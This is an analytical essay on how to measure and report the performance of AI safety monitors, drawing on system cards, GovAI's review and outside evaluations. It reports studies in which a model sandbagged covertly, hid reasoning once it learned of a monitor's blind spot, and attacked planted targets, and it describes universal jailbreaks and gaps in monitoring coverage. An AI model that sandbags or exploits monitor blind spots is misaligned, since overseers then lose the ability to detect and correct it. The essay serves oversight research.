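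The intervals are wider than ordinary ones because they have to hold at every look. One common type, based on the normal approximation, is at best about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many sessions. The developer chooses the sample size at which the ratio of widths is smallest. The ratio stays below 2 from a tenth of that size to ten times that size.

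A long period with a low miss rate can also delay a warning, because GLIDE's method tracks the average over the whole history. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of the test sessions for 40 weeks, then a new attack technique becomes common and the monitor misses 50%. The overall average passes 20% only in the fourteenth week after the change, whereas an average over the latest eight weeks passes it in the third week. In both cases the warning comes later still, because the lower end of the interval has to pass 20%.

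The company can shorten the delay by combining human labels with a larger number of labels from a language-model judge. GLIDE's version starts from the rate in the human-labelled sessions, then adds a weighted correction for how far the judge's rate in the remaining sessions differs from its rate in the human-labelled ones. The weight must come from earlier weeks only, because the guarantee would no longer hold if the company chose it after seeing the current week's labels.

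Even when a warning is valid, the miss rate measured up to that point tends to be too high, because the warning is most likely to come in a week when chance has added to the misses. Similarly, when a company ends a trial of a new monitor as soon as its lead becomes significant, the measured lead tends to be too large. In both cases, the company should measure recall again on new sessions before deciding how much it has fallen or risen.

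## What evaluation reports state and what they leave out

People outside a company can judge its monitor only from what the company publishes or lets them inspect. They need to know how many harmful and benign sessions the test contained, how many of each the monitor flagged, where the sessions came from, and what happened after a flag. Developers have begun to publish some of this information, mostly recall.

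### From a flag to a human decision

GovAI's 2026 review *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* covers what AI companies publish about offline monitoring, in which monitors read the transcripts of a company's own agents after the agents have acted. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, knew of only two companies that had published anything on the subject, Anthropic and OpenAI. It concluded that outsiders cannot assess how effective either company's monitoring is overall.

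Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attack transcripts, and Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag them. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it, and Anthropic does not report how many reach human review.

The difference can be large. Suppose a company's monitor reads 95% of agent sessions and flags 90% of the attacks among them. Later filters keep 70% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks that reach them. The share of attacks that lead to any action is then

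0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 54%

A company that published only the 90% flag rate would be telling the truth, but most readers would imagine a much better system.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. If 40 of 100 harmful sessions are obvious, and the monitor catches those 40 and 10 of the other 60, it will flag every session that employees report, but its recall is only 50%. Even for obvious cases, a perfect record on only ten reports is compatible with a recall as low as 74%.

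GovAI makes five recommendations to companies:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones, since the second and third figures are informative only if they are.

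Multiplying the first three shares gives an overall figure like the one calculated above. The fifth recommendation is the hardest to check, because nobody has more than a handful of real attacks to compare with. The list also leaves out false alarms and sample sizes. A pipeline that sent every transcript to a person would score 100% on the second measure, and its false alarms would show up only indirectly, when overloaded reviewers escalated fewer attacks.

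In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that more serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. The 30-minute figure covers only cases that the monitor caught, and the coverage figure depends on how well the company knows its own pipeline. METR and Redwood Research later found that about 10% of traffic may have gone unreviewed. Their finding covers a different period and perhaps different traffic, but it shows why outsiders would want to verify the coverage figure.

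### Monitor performance in two system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives recall for the monitors that look for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult by using borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of harm that had not appeared in real use.

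| Domain | Recall on prompts | Recall on responses | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The section on monitor performance gives no false-positive rate, precision, sample size or confidence interval. If the 80.6% came from about 100 examples, its 95% interval would run from about 72% to 87%. With 1,000 examples it would run from 78% to 83%. OpenAI also says performance is comparable to GPT-5.5's but gives no test size or margin, so readers cannot tell how large a decline would still count as comparable.

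The overall figure presumably counts a case as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the response. If so, and if all three figures come from the same cases, checking prompts in cybersecurity adds only 0.8 points to the recall from checking responses. Two checks that missed cases independently would together have reached about 95% recall, so these two seem to miss mostly the same cases.

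Without a false-positive rate, it is also hard to interpret OpenAI's claim that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. The increase could come from better detection, a lower blocking threshold or more attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can cause friction for benign users, and lets people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Being able to retry makes each false alarm less disruptive, but readers still can't tell how many false alarms there are.

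Recall on a fixed set of cases is also a poor guide to how well a system withstands attackers who adapt. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, in every round of its cybersecurity testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. These findings are more informative than the 80.6% for a reader worried about skilled attackers.

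OpenAI's own automated search found a universal jailbreak that solved 10.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark despite the safeguards. After further mitigations, the rate fell to 0%. The 0% figure covers only one attack, which OpenAI had just used to improve the safeguards, so it resembles a result on training data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives sample sizes and intervals for some monitor tests, including tests on which the monitors did poorly. In one, OpenAI instructed the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor's recall was below 11%, compared with nearly 100% when GPT-5.6 Sol received the same instructions. On a set of software tasks, its recall for Astra was zero. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also sees the model's actions, caught 2.1% of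 the deliberate failures on the software tasks and almost none on the questions. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

The test used 400 questions and 50 software tasks, with three attempts at each, and OpenAI reports 95% Wilson intervals. If the intervals treat attempts at the same task as independent but their correlation is 0.5, the intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. Wider intervals would hardly change the conclusion, because the gap between 11% and nearly 100% is so large.

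The card gives both error rates for one test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran on the model together with its safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from about 1%.

OpenAI also comes closer to following GovAI's second recommendation here. It tested whether its production monitoring would give sabotage by Astra the highest priority, which pages the security team, and found that the model had some success at avoiding this. For customers' use of Astra, OpenAI names one programming interface that its misalignment monitor does not cover and another where the monitor can send alerts for some requests but cannot pause the agent. It does not give the share of traffic involved in either case.

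### Fewer flags or fewer detections

One of OpenAI's main results on Astra's alignment compares how many times a monitor flagged Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for misbehaviour. OpenAI had both models continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, with simulated tool responses, and the monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems.

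Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, which readers can check because OpenAI gives the counts. If the two counts are independent, the interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. If no task was flagged for both models, a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, and any overlap would make the p-value smaller.

Weaker detection is harder to rule out. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' reasoning, and it reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's. The flags would then correspond to about 81 cases for Sol and 85 for Astra, so there would be no improvement. A gap that wide seems unlikely, since OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are incriminating even without the reasoning. Astra also never attacked a planted target outside its assigned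 task in a test that depended on its actions, while Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. But the card gives no recall for either model on the simulated coding tasks, so readers have to judge the gap themselves.

Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, this puts an upper limit of about one in 18,000 on the rate of such flags. If the monitor recognised only a tenth of such behaviour, the behaviour itself could occur in up to about one in 1,800 tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in its post on measuring alignment that rare failures may require prolonged observation, and that when safeguards block an action, researchers learn less about what the model would have done without them.

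The next table compares the disclosures.

| Disclosure | What it includes | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offline monitoring, as GovAI describes it | Share of synthetic attacks flagged | Share that reaches human review |
| OpenAI's internal coding monitor, March 2026 | Coverage, agreement with employee reports | Recall on harm that employees overlook |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 misuse monitors | Recall, sources of test cases | False-positive rate, precision, sample size, intervals |
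| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra sandbagging monitors | Recall, sample size, intervals | Recall when nobody has told the model to sandbag |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra misalignment flags | Number of flags and tasks | The monitor's recall for each model |

A report that uses a lenient method can still be useful if it describes the method. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compares the new model's rates of disallowed content with GPT-5.5's at a significance level of 10%, and notes that it did not correct for multiple comparisons. The two significant changes were a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in disallowed mental health responses. If OpenAI had made ten independent comparisons and nothing had really changed, there would have been a 65% chance of at least one significant result. Readers who know the method can treat the two findings as provisional.

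### Guidance on reporting

Medicine has had a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, called STARD, since 2003, and STARD-AI extends it to tests that use AI. Researchers who follow STARD publish a table of the test's results against the patients' true condition, with confidence intervals for the accuracy figures. They also explain how they chose the sample size, whether they fixed the cut-off in advance, and how they handled inconclusive or missing results. For a monitor, the results table would be the four-cell table from which a reader can calculate all the basic rates.

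Official guidance on AI is more general. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to rigorous evaluation, which includes validity and reproducibility. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance in 2026 on benchmark evaluations and statistical models for analysing them. It distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. A company that expects its monitor to face new attacks needs the second measure, which usually has a wider uncertainty interval.

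### A weak claim made complete

Suppose the company's monitor is described as "99% accurate, with no false negatives". This could be true if the test had 20 harmful sessions and 980 benign ones, and the monitor flagged all the harmful sessions and ten of the benign ones. A monitor with 87% recall would flag all 20 harmful sessions about 6% of the time. A complete statement, based on a larger test, might read as follows.

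> In September, version 3 of the monitor processed 200 harmful agent sessions and 10,000 benign ones. Outside testers who had not seen the training data produced the harmful sessions, each from a different task. The benign sessions were a random sample of that month's benign traffic. Two reviewers labelled every session without seeing the monitor's output. The developers had tried 12 versions and used separate data to choose this one and its threshold. It flagged 160 harmful sessions (80%, 95% interval 74% to 85%) and 100 benign ones (1.0%, interval 0.8% to 1.2%). It flagged 8 of the 40 sabotage sessions (20%). The previous monitor, at the same false-positive rate, flagged 140 of the same 200 harmful sessions (difference 10 points, interval 3 to 17). If one session in 1,000 is harmful, about 7% of flags will be correct. The monitor processes 98% of live sessions. Of the 160 flagged harmful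 sessions, 148 reached a reviewer, half of them within ten minutes of the harmful act, and reviewers escalated 140.

| Addition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Version and month | An old result for a monitor that has since changed |
| Separate counts for harmful and benign sessions | High accuracy that comes almost entirely from benign sessions |
| A different task for each attack | Two hundred variants of one attack |
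| Outside testers without the training data | Attacks that the monitor has already seen |
| Random sample of benign traffic | A low false-positive rate on unusually easy sessions |
| Labels assigned without the verdict | Labels that follow the monitor's own mistakes |
| Number of versions, and separate data for choosing | The luckiest of 12 test results |
| Intervals | A perfect score that rests on 20 cases |
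| Result for sabotage | An average that conceals a serious weakness |
| Previous monitor at the same false-positive rate | A gain that comes only from a lower threshold |
| Precision at a stated prevalence | The belief that most flags are correct |
| Coverage, review, delay and escalation | Flags that come too late or that nobody acts on |

Based on the last figures, about 69% of such attacks would lead to action (98% of 140/200). The statement still does not cover attacks unlike those the testers produced.

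### Secrecy and outside checks

Developers have a reason to withhold some of this. OpenAI describes the safeguards sections of both system cards as public summaries of internal reports that include information attackers might use.

An experiment in the Astra card gives this concern some support. When OpenAI told the model to attack a planted target, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message saying that this monitor was present and could not see the model's actions. The model wrote far less reasoning, some successful attacks contained no reasoning, and the monitor's recall fell substantially. A monitor that also read the actions still caught every attack. Knowing about a monitor's blind spot can therefore help a model evade the monitor, even without being asked to.

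People may also benefit from such knowledge. The UK AISI testers who found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' labels as they appeared, none of which real attackers would have. OpenAI reports no comparison with testers who lacked this access, so it is unclear how much the access helped.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for details an attacker could use, such as the wording of a policy, the value of a threshold or the recall on each narrow type of attack, than for general statistics. A sample size or confidence interval is almost useless to an attacker, and an overall false-positive rate is only slightly more useful. OpenAI already discloses that its monitors catch less in cybersecurity than in biology, which helps an attacker more than the number of test cases would. The risk of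 evasion is therefore a poor reason to leave sample sizes and false-positive rates out of a system card.

GovAI wants companies to publish their monitoring coverage for each type of deployment, but a person or model that knew which activity was unmonitored could misbehave there. A company could publish coverage for broad categories and show the exact gaps only to outside evaluators.

Publishing individual incidents is another partial solution. OpenAI does this under its misalignment reporting framework so that others can examine the evidence and OpenAI's interpretation of it. Readers can learn from these incidents what kinds of misbehaviour a monitor can catch, but not how much it misses.

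*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers having outside evaluators work on site at the company, so that they can check more without the company publishing more. They could examine which flags go to a reviewer, how quickly someone reads them, how the company handled past flags, and whether those reviews came soon enough to prevent harm. This would cover much of what GovAI wants companies to report. A pilot by METR suggests that such assessments of internal agent monitoring are practical and valuable.

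However, outside evaluators' findings can go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitoring. Verifying a company's own logs, or following flags through escalation and review, can take a long time and a great deal of computing. In their review of the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They had planned two days on site but needed six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model usage fees. The public sees only what the evaluators are free to publish, so their reports need the same counts and intervals as the developer's own.
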